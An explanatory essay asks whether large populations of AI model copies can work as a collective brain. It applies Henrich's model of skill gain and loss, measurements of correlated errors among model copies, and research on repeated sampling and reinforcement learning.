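# Whether populations of AI copies meet the conditions for a collective brain

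## What a collective brain is and what it requires

A collective brain is a population whose members try different things and learn from one another, and so produce technology that none of them could produce alone. The idea comes from the study of cultural evolution, which treats skills, tools and customs as things people learn from others and change as they pass them on. Researchers in that field use the idea to explain why some societies accumulated many tools and much know-how while others, whose people were just as clever, accumulated little or lost what they had.

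The idea matters for artificial intelligence because AI companies run many copies of one trained model. Each copy can work on its own problem, and today's hardware can run millions of them at once. Such a population could invent things far beyond the reach of a single copy if it works as a collective brain. But if every copy makes the same attempts and the same mistakes, a million of them may find little more than one copy would find with more time. The theory of human collective brains gives fairly exact conditions for telling these cases apart.

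### Invention without lone inventors

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that innovation no more needs "heroic geniuses" than a thought needs one particular neuron. They contrast their theory with the common belief that a few exceptional people invent things and everybody else adopts them. Humans are unusually good at learning from others, and they tend to learn from successful people. Over generations, useful changes accumulate until the result exceeds what one person could invent in a lifetime. This process is called cumulative culture, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole result or even why it works.

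On this account, new ideas come from luck, from recombining existing ideas and from small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when some rubber touched a hot stove, but he already knew the industry's problems and so could recognise a solution. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection separately, had both read Malthus and travelled among island chains. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that these are case studies and that nobody has systematically counted how inventions come about. As with Darwin and Wallace, two people with the same inputs tend to reach the same idea, and the second then adds little to the stock of ideas.

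Other evidence is more systematic. In Oceania, islands with larger populations and closer contact with other islands tend to have more tools and more complex ones. Larger cities produce more patents per person. In laboratory experiments where each "generation" of participants learns a difficult task from an earlier one, skill builds up when each learner can watch more teachers. In one such experiment that began with a generation of experts, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level when later learners had fewer teachers.

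Muthukrishna and Henrich group the causes under sociality, transmission fidelity and transmission variance, the last being the spread in what learners end up with. A later restatement of the theory, *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, speaks of cultural trait diversity in place of transmission variance. Sociality covers both the size of a population and the links within it, and with AI the two easily come apart, since a company can start a million copies that never exchange a word. Treating them separately gives four conditions:

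- Effective population size is the number of members who make attempts and whose results others could learn from, after a discount for members who merely duplicate one another.
- Diversity of trials is how much the members' attempts differ. A trial is one attempt at a solution or invention that could turn out better than what exists.
- Transmission fidelity is how much of a skill or finding survives when one member learns it from another.
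- Connectedness is how many others each member can learn from, and how quickly findings spread.

Strengthening one condition can weaken another. Close connection makes it more likely that two useful ideas will come together, but it also lets everyone copy the same few successful people, which reduces variety. Muthukrishna and Henrich infer that the best level of connection is short of the maximum, and they think human societies are still below it. Experiments on partly connected groups have explored the same trade-off.

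### Henrich's model of gaining and losing skill

The mathematics goes back to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), which uses Tasmania as its test case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the gap arose because Tasmanians lost tools they had once made. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every one in layers 3,000 years younger. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Henrich wanted to know how people with ordinary learning abilities could lose useful skills and fail to regain them for thousands of years.

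The model has *N* learners, each with some level of skill at, say, making nets. In every round, which may stand for a generation, all of them try to copy the most skilled member. Most fall short. A few, through luck, error or experiment, end up better than the person they copied, and the best of these becomes the one whom everybody copies in the next round. Two numbers describe the copying:

- α (alpha) is the loss in copying. The most common result lies α below the skill of the best member.
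- β (beta) is the spread of the learners' results around that point.

Henrich draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its mean is 0.577β above its most common value (0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded). The best of *N* draws is, on average, β ln *N* above that mean, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The change in average skill over one round then follows in two steps. Learners aim at the best member and not at the average one, which lifts their target by β ln *N*. Copying then costs them α, of which the long upper tail gives back 0.577β. Together:

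change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

When the result is positive, the population accumulates skill. When it is negative, skill drains away. Setting the change to zero and solving for *N* gives the size at which a population just holds its own:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α = 7 and β = 1, the exponent is 6.423, so a population needs about 616 members to avoid losing the skill. If β is halved, so that learners' results differ half as much, the exponent rises to 13.423 and the population needs about 675,000 members, about 1,100 times as many.

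| Spread of results (β), with α = 7 | Members needed to avoid losing skill |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 616 |
| 0.75 | 6,350 |
| 0.5 | 675,000 |
| 0.25 | about 810 billion |

The population needed rises so steeply because the equation includes only the logarithm of population, while β multiplies every positive term. Doubling the population adds 0.69β to each round's change, but doubling β doubles the whole gain. Making up for low variety therefore takes a very large increase in population.

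Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and excludes children, the old and the sex that did not practise a given craft, which leaves about 800 learners. By the equation, 800 learners can sustain a skill only if its ratio of α to β is no higher than about 7.3. A harder skill fades even if gifted individuals occasionally reinvent it, because the next learners lose it again. Easier skills can keep improving meanwhile, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer over the same period.

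Anthropologists dispute whether population size explains the toolkits of real societies. Critics find no link between the two in many groups and suspect that the model's result depends on its assumptions about how skill is distributed. Defenders reply that the critics used census populations when they should have counted the people who learn from one another.

Another assumption, that learners always know who is best, matters more for AI. Henrich points out that it favours improvement, so a population that loses skill in the model would do no better with poorer judgement. If learners instead chose their teacher at random, the pool they select from would in effect be one person. Then ln *N* would be zero and the change per round would be −α + 0.577β, a loss for any hard skill however large the population. Henrich's appendix covers an intermediate case, where learners cannot see a skill and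 must judge by results, such as the number of animals a hunter has killed. Selection then improves a skill only to the extent that the skill affects those results and that good results attract learners.

The counterpart for AI is a checker, meaning any procedure that reliably identifies a correct or better answer, such as a software test suite or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. With a good checker, a population of copies can meet Henrich's assumption more fully than any human society has. No comparable checker exists for a research plan or a short story, so a large *N* may help much less in those cases than the equation suggests.

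### What copies share and where they differ

A language model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and they are identical in every copy. Often many copies run on a single shared set of weights. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analyzes Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack handles many users in one batch, so a single pass over the weights serves many copies, each working on a different user's text. For requests of ordinary length, total output keeps rising until the batch reaches roughly 870 users, each served by one copy.

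Copies differ in their context, the text each one works from, which includes instructions, messages, files and its own earlier work. They also differ by chance. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same context can therefore produce different tokens at any point, and because each token is added to the context for the next, a small difference can grow. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable.

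All of β in a population of copies has to come from context and chance. People have far more sources of variation, because they grew up in different families, trades and places and have different brains. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which a higher temperature made the output of language models more varied, but still more clustered than human writing. They suggest this is partly because such studies compare a changing population of individuals with a handful of models that summarise past data.

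Transmission fidelity has to be assessed separately for the skills in the weights and for what a copy finds out while it works. Starting a new copy passes on everything in the weights without loss. Henrich's model excludes this case, because a learner has zero probability of exactly matching the teacher, but he notes that perfect replication would mean α = 0 and β = 0. With those values, the equation gives zero change in skill for every *N*. A population of copies therefore cannot lose the skills in its weights the way the Tasmanians lost their bone tools, and it does not gain any by growing.

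A finding that one copy makes while working exists only in that copy's context, and it is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. Another copy can learn it only by reading a message or a file, so α depends on how complete the note is and how well the reader uses it. Identical weights could do harm here, because copies may well misread a hard-to-follow note in the same way. Henrich describes the same problem in humans. When a skill is hard to imitate and learners tend to make the same mistakes, α is large and β is small, which is the combination that requires the largest population.

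AI copies are not connected by default. A copy helping one customer cannot see what another copy is doing for the next. Developers have to link them, for instance through a shared folder, a message channel or an agent that assigns the work. A finding can then reach thousands of copies in seconds, far faster than news travels among craftsmen or scientists, although each copy can take in only as much text as its context holds.

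### How many copies there are

There is no public count of running copies, so estimates start from chips or tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, divides the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models produced each day by the number equivalent to one person's working day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. On a set of software tasks, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These figures measure equivalent human work on tasks the models can do, and the number of sessions open at any moment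 could be quite different.

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contains. At 35 tokens a second for each user, the minimum speed in that analysis, this is between 14 million and 570 million simultaneous streams of text. Actual traffic at any one company is smaller. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services, and Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of those were output, which is just under 4 million streams at the same speed.

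Li and Bye (2026) look further ahead in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also for Epoch AI, using expected shipments of memory chips between 2025 and 2027. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, which is close to what a copy means here. The hardware from those years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. These figures estimate capacity rather than the number of agents actually running, and slow construction of data centres could delay that capacity. It will also be split among many models, so there will be fewer copies of any one model than these totals.

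These populations are still enormous compared with 800 Tasmanians, but under Henrich's equation the extra size may help little. A hundred million members, all able to learn from the best, could sustain skills with a ratio of α to β up to about 19, compared with 7.3 for the 800. A population 125,000 times as large could therefore sustain skills only 2.6 times as difficult by this measure. If α were the same for both and the copies' results varied a little under two-fifths as much as people's, the hundred million copies would do no better than the 800 people. The comparison also overstates the copies' advantage, because it counts each copy as a full member even where their results rise and fall together.

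If copies pass on findings almost perfectly, α approaches zero and the threshold in the equation disappears. A population of any size then improves, as long as β is above zero and the population can tell which result is best. How fast it improves depends on variety. No published measurement of α and β for a population of copies shows which of these cases is closer to reality, and both values surely vary by task.

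### Henrich's conditions applied to people who use AI

Zhong and colleagues have added AI to Henrich's model, but their population consists of people, who learn from one another and may use AI as they do so. They assume that AI makes learning more accurate, which lowers α, and makes people's results more alike, which lowers β. They compare people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but still doing most of the work, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

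In their main comparison, using AI as a complement cut α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute cut both by half. They ran each condition 100 times. Populations that used AI as a substitute had the higher median skill at first, but those that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. This follows from Henrich's equation. Halving both α and β leaves their ratio unchanged, so the threshold does not move, but a population that was gaining skill now gains it half as fast. The substitute populations lead early because they lose less skill in copying, and they fall behind later because learners' results vary less. Substitution also did more damage in larger populations, as expected, because β multiplies the logarithm of *N*.

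People in the simulation nevertheless drift towards using AI as a substitute, because they copy those who appear more skilled and substitution benefits each individual immediately. When anyone can meet anyone, substitution displaces both using AI as a complement and using no AI. Dividing the population into groups can change this. In one simulation of 1,000 people in three groups, with 85% of encounters within groups, complementary use became dominant because the groups that practised it eventually did better and others copied them. Across a wider set of runs with different settings, this happened reliably only when more than 90% of encounters were within groups.

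Zhong and colleagues assumed the sizes of the cuts in α and β, and they acknowledge that Henrich's model has been cited far more often than it has been tested. Their simulation includes no copies that learn from other copies, so it provides little direct evidence about such populations. The concern behind the simulation still applies to them. If people's work becomes more alike when they all draw on one model, then copies of that model, which have nothing else to draw on, are likely to be even more alike. Zhong and colleagues recommend replacing one general model with several specialised models trained on different data, to preserve some variety between them. They also mention, but did not simulate, the possibility that a large population of AI models will eventually supply the variety that individual users have lost.

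## How many independent minds a set of copies amounts to

Copies of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so counting every copy makes *N* too large in Henrich's equation. The standard statistical correction applies to averages, and it makes *N* far too small when only the best attempt counts.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Suppose two advisers answer a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and both say yes. The probability that they are right is 84.5% if they worked separately, but only 70% if one repeated the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses this case to prove that nobody can tell from the answers alone which probability is correct. The title refers to the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

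Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation ρ measures how closely two members' results vary together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, worked out how much such correlation reduces a poll's precision when pollsters question clusters of people, such as neighbours, who tend to answer alike.

Take *N* answers, each with variance σ², where every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). The average of independent answers has a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers whose average would be just as reliable:

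effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

If the errors in *N* answers have correlation ρ, the answers are equivalent to *N* independent ones when ρ = 0 and to one when ρ = 1. For any ρ in between, the equivalent number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as *N* grows. At ρ = 0.5, ten answers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 2. There is a ceiling because averaging cannot remove the error that all the answers share.

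### Measurements of shared error

Developers often use panels of language models to grade the output of other models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, making the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

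All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The difficulty of the pairs, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, accounted for only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with finer categories.

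Kohli estimates that ten of the human labellers were worth 5.8 independent votes on the same task, and between 4 and 5 on two similar ones, so people are not fully independent either. The comparison somewhat favours people, because human majorities defined the correct answers. If all the models read sentences in a way that most people don't, that would count as shared error.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. As the market grew from 5 copies to 40, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market was never more accurate than a single copy.

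Some of this similarity comes from a late stage of training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 models from before and after this stage. They found that it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Raising Llama's sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy by about two points.

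Estimation problems show more directly which part of an error the copies share. A Fermi problem asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 models. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's mean error on that problem, which all its copies share, and the answer's deviation from that mean. In the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance. By the Kish formula, 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 estimates reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had shared no error on any problem, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%.

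On any one problem, however, the deviations of two copies were almost uncorrelated. The copies drew independently from the same distribution, which was centred on a wrong answer. Three rounds of debate made their answers 93% less spread out but changed their shared error by less than 1%. These were small models with extended reasoning switched off, so a frontier model could have a different ρ. The value also depends on the choice of problems, and is higher when the model's mean error varies widely between them.

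Copies may share an error because they read the same faulty source, or because they misread it in the same way. Bara measured both effects by having a small model read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. The model had to work out a total from three figures, and even the correct total differed at random from the company's true revenue. The memos' errors alone would give reports on the same memo a correlation of 0.33, making any number of them equivalent to at most three independent reports. But the copies' reading errors also had a correlation of 0.72 with one another, which raises the overall correlation to 0.81 and lowers the maximum to about 1.2.

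Anyone who treated copies' reports on the same memo as independent would be badly overconfident. With 32 such reports, a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time did so only 26% of the time. With 16 reports, each from a different memo about the same company, the figure was 93%. Copies of one model can therefore supply nearly independent evidence if each reads something different.

Contact between copies can have the opposite effect. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports on teams of up to 30 copies that answered questions and then revised their answers. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's finding that people pulling a rope together each contribute less as the group grows. In some teams the copies debated, meaning they saw one another's answers. In others each copy saw only its own earlier answer, or answers to unrelated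 questions. The paper measures effective number by the variety of final answers, so a team split evenly between three answers scores 3.

By Bertalanič and Fortuna's measure, thirty debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, amounted to about 1.2 independent minds on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic word problems. When the copies could not see one another's answers, they amounted to about 6 on the word problems. To fit that result, Bertalanič and Fortuna let ρ fall slowly as the team grows, which removes the ceiling. But the extra variety did not improve the team's vote. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% whether the copies debated or worked alone, so most of the gain came from having another try. The measure also counts agreement on the right answer as lost variety, which may partly explain why larger models scored even lower.

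### When only the best attempt counts

These effective numbers all concern groups that average or vote. An invention needs only one good attempt, provided someone recognises it. A companion study, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), evaluated the same answers in both ways. On Fermi problems, a single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time. Averaging the estimates of 30 copies raised this only to 33.4%, but on 57.3% of the problems at least one of the 30 copies came that close. Some of those close answers were surely lucky guesses, and the group would need a checker to pick them out and benefit from them.

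A simple model shows how correlation affects the best attempt. Let the quality of each copy's result be the sum of a part that all copies share, *S*, and a private part, *P*, drawn separately for each copy:

result = √ρ × *S* + √(1 − ρ) × *P*

Both parts follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots give each result a standard deviation of 1 and any two results a correlation of ρ. *S* is the same for every copy, so the best copy has the highest *P*. Since *S* averages zero, the expected best of *N* copies is √(1 − ρ) times the expected best of *N* independent draws.

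The expected best of *N* independent draws is an integral, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that is accurate for any *N* from 2 to 100 million:

expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴

The best of a million independent minds would lie 4.87 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between copies, ρ, is 0.9, the private part of each copy's result is multiplied by √0.1, or 0.316. The best of a million copies then lies only 1.54 standard deviations above the average, which ten independent minds would match. At ρ = 0.5, the best copy lies 3.44 standard deviations above the average, which would take about 2,000 independent minds to match.

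| Correlation (ρ) among a million copies | Effective number when averaging | Expected best, in standard deviations | Independent minds with the same expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.62 | roughly 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.67 | about 160 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.49 | fewer than 2 |

The two effective numbers differ so much because averaging cancels the part private to each copy, leaving *S*, while a search for the best attempt selects among those private parts. Once they have cancelled, averaging over more copies doesn't help, but the best attempt keeps improving slowly with each added copy. At ρ = 0.9, going from a million copies to a hundred million raises the equivalent number of independent minds from 10 to about 17. Lowering ρ to 0.5 with a million copies raises it from 10 to 2,000.

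In their companion study, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 in whether answers were right or wrong, across 13 models and five sets of questions. The correlation averaged 0.66 for the two models that reasoned before answering and 0.81 for the others. If the quality of inventions were equally correlated, a million copies would match about 270 independent minds at 0.66 and 36 at 0.81. That is a large assumption, because the questions had short, known answers and an invention may take weeks of work. Reasoning doesn't always reduce correlation. When Kohli had the nine judges reason step by step, their mean correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

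### What correlation does to β

In Henrich's model, too, the population advances through its best member. Variation that all learners share raises or lowers everyone together, so it creates no differences for selection to act on. If this shared part averages out over the rounds, only the variation private to each learner contributes to progress, and for copies with correlation ρ the spread β shrinks to β√(1 − ρ).

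With the reduced spread, a skill that takes 616 independent learners to sustain (α = 7, β = 1) takes about 11,200 learners at ρ = 0.5 and about 2.3 billion at ρ = 0.9. When copying is nearly lossless, no such threshold applies and correlation only slows progress. At ρ = 0.9, learners then gain a little under a third as much per round as the same number of independent learners would.

But the shared part of the error may not average out. Henrich's learners make fresh errors in every round, while copies work from the same weights each time. If those weights lead every copy to overlook a certain kind of solution, the copies will probably overlook it again in the next round, even when they start from the best result of the last one. The Fermi debates are a small example, since the shared error was as large after three rounds as before.

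### What the simple model leaves out

Real correlations vary from pair to pair. Among the nine judges, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a narrower range, from 0.53 to 0.69, among three different models that judged how prediction-market questions had turned out.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, the two most similar models were DeepSeek and Llama, which both have openly available weights.

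An average over all pairs can hide how the copies cluster. Suppose a million copies work from 1,000 different sets of notes, and copies with the same notes always produce the same result. The mean correlation over all pairs is only 0.001. With that value, the expected-best calculation gives nearly a million independent minds, when there are 1,000. The Kish formula gives the right answer, but only because copies within a cluster are identical.

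The number of independent minds that a set of copies matches also depends on the shape of the distribution. Very good results are rarer under a normal distribution than under Henrich's Gumbel distribution. If both the private part of each copy's result and the results of independent minds follow a Gumbel distribution, a million copies match about 80 independent minds at ρ = 0.9, instead of the 10 under a normal distribution, and about 17,500 at ρ = 0.5. Long tails occur in practice. In Bara's experiment, 1.2% of reading errors lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, over four times the share in a normal distribution. But the tail can also end abruptly, because no number of copies will find a solution that depends on something the model cannot work out from its weights and context.

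Finally, ρ depends on what the copies are doing. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports much stronger correlations on trivia and common misconceptions than on mathematics, and often stronger correlations when agents debated or passed answers along a chain than when they worked separately. Most of the measurements above come from copies that received the same short question. Copies that work for days on different parts of a problem build up different contexts, which could lower ρ, as the separate memos did in the revenue experiment. ρ may rise again once the copies read one another's notes. Developers can also lower ρ by mixing different models.

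## Drawing many answers from one model when a checker can pick the right one

In the simplest population of copies, the copies don't communicate. A developer gives one model the same problem many times, and a checker searches the answers for a correct one. The copies share their weights and context, so their answers differ only by chance, and each attempt starts without the results of earlier ones. In Henrich's model this would be a single round with a large *N* and a reliable way to recognise the best result.

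### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then *k* separate attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A test's coverage is the average of this quantity over its problems. Researchers also call coverage pass@k, so pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt.

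On one problem, coverage rises fast. With *p* = 1/1,000 it is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. A test that mixes easy and hard problems behaves differently. Suppose that half the problems have *p* = 1/1,000 and the other half *p* = 1/1,000,000:

| Attempts per problem | Coverage, easier half | Coverage, harder half | Coverage, whole test | Independent minds with the same coverage |
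|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% | about 760 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1% | 50% | about 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | about 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | about 3,400 |

Coverage barely rises between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, because the copies have already solved the easier half of the problems and have made far too few attempts to solve the harder half. Real tests contain many levels of difficulty, so coverage rises more evenly. If a test had equally many problems at *p* = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts would let the copies solve roughly one more group, and coverage would rise by about the same number of points each time.

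The last column compares the copies with minds that are equally capable on average and make one attempt each, but each find a different random half of the problems hard. Ten thousand such minds would solve 99% of the problems, while ten thousand copies solve only 50% because they all find the same half hard.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found this shared weakness in real answers. They analysed 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, in five separate sessions. Over the whole test, the success of two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40, almost entirely because some problems were harder than others. After accounting for difficulty, the correlation was below 0.001, so the copies shared the same value of *p* on each problem but their successes were otherwise almost uncorrelated.

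Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how the spread of problem difficulty shapes the curve. If the density of problems at small values of *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), then the share still unsolved after many attempts is proportional to *k*^(−*b*). Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts if *b* = 1, but ten times as many if *b* = 0.3, because very hard problems are more common. They also proved the converse, that a curve of this shape implies this distribution of very hard problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for coverage.

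### Returns to sampling in practice

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made repeated sampling a subject of its own. They found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising as they went from one answer per problem to 10,000, often by similar amounts for each tenfold increase. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

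None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the same programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. Random sampling gives almost any text some tiny probability, so *p* is hardly ever exactly zero, but no feasible number of attempts helps if *p* is, say, one in 10^30.

Failures alone cannot show how small *p* is. Ten thousand failures in a row on one problem suggest that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000, but a million attempts might still solve it. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* attempts per problem also do not determine a whole test's coverage at more than *n* attempts, however many problems the test has. Any forecast for more attempts depends on an assumption about the hardest problems.

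Returns can also diminish sooner than the early results suggested. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 29% to 46%, but the first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5. A hundred further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solution. More attempts could still solve them, since a problem that takes ten steps, each with an even chance of success, needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of a solution. Epoch AI guessed that coverage would level off below 50% for GPT-5 and below 70% for all the models it had tried combined. Models released in 2026 have gone well past 70%, so better weights raised *p* on problems where more attempts had stopped helping.

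Newer figures are harder to compare because an "attempt" is no longer a fixed amount of work. In a discussion among users of Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, Rute (2026) notes that some developers count a whole agent run as one attempt, even if it calls a model thousands of times. Two provers with similar methods and computing budgets can therefore report very different values of *k*.

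### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what many attempts can reach

Developers now also use checkers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each training problem several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. This reliably improves the first attempt. Researchers dispute whether it also lets a model solve new problems, or whether the model concentrates on solutions it already favours and loses rarer ones. Losing rarer solutions would matter little to someone who asks once, but it would matter more to a population of copies, which benefits when a few copies find a correct answer that most miss.

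Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before training than after. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to school-level problems, and found that the original model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, compared with 23 for the trained model.

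Most later studies also find that training lets a model solve few new problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or being right more often, and problems new to the model added at most 2.1 points. Some of the evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training cut the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633, but the test had 30 problems, so the drop is a single problem.

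The arithmetic of coverage suggests why narrowing happens. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated *p* is 1/8, and its coverage at 256 attempts is already so close to 100% that training cannot noticeably raise it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most training updates go to such problems, adding nothing to coverage while making the model's answers more alike. They trained a model on the same problems 20 times. Over the last 15 passes, first-attempt success on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds the losses in problems that the original model rarely solves, because correct answers to them seldom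 appear among so few training attempts.

Common training methods score each attempt against the average of its batch, so when every attempt at a problem fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by first training the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and repeated the process for three rounds. Coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new ability came at least partly from the teacher, so the models were learning from others as much as from practice.

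But a teacher isn't always necessary. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times and found that ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then dropped from training the problems that the model solved in more than three of eight attempts, and gave most weight to those where all eight had failed. They also penalised failures directly, so that the model could still learn from problems it had failed every time. First-attempt success rose on all four tests, and coverage at 256 attempts at least matched the original model's on each.

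A much larger training run gives further evidence that narrowing is not inevitable. The coding company Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows average and best-of-several performance rising together in a model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor never trained on the same problem twice, which may have prevented the overtraining that Chen and colleagues describe. *Composition-RL* (2026) also reports higher coverage, but with at most 32 attempts, which is often too few for the original model to catch up.

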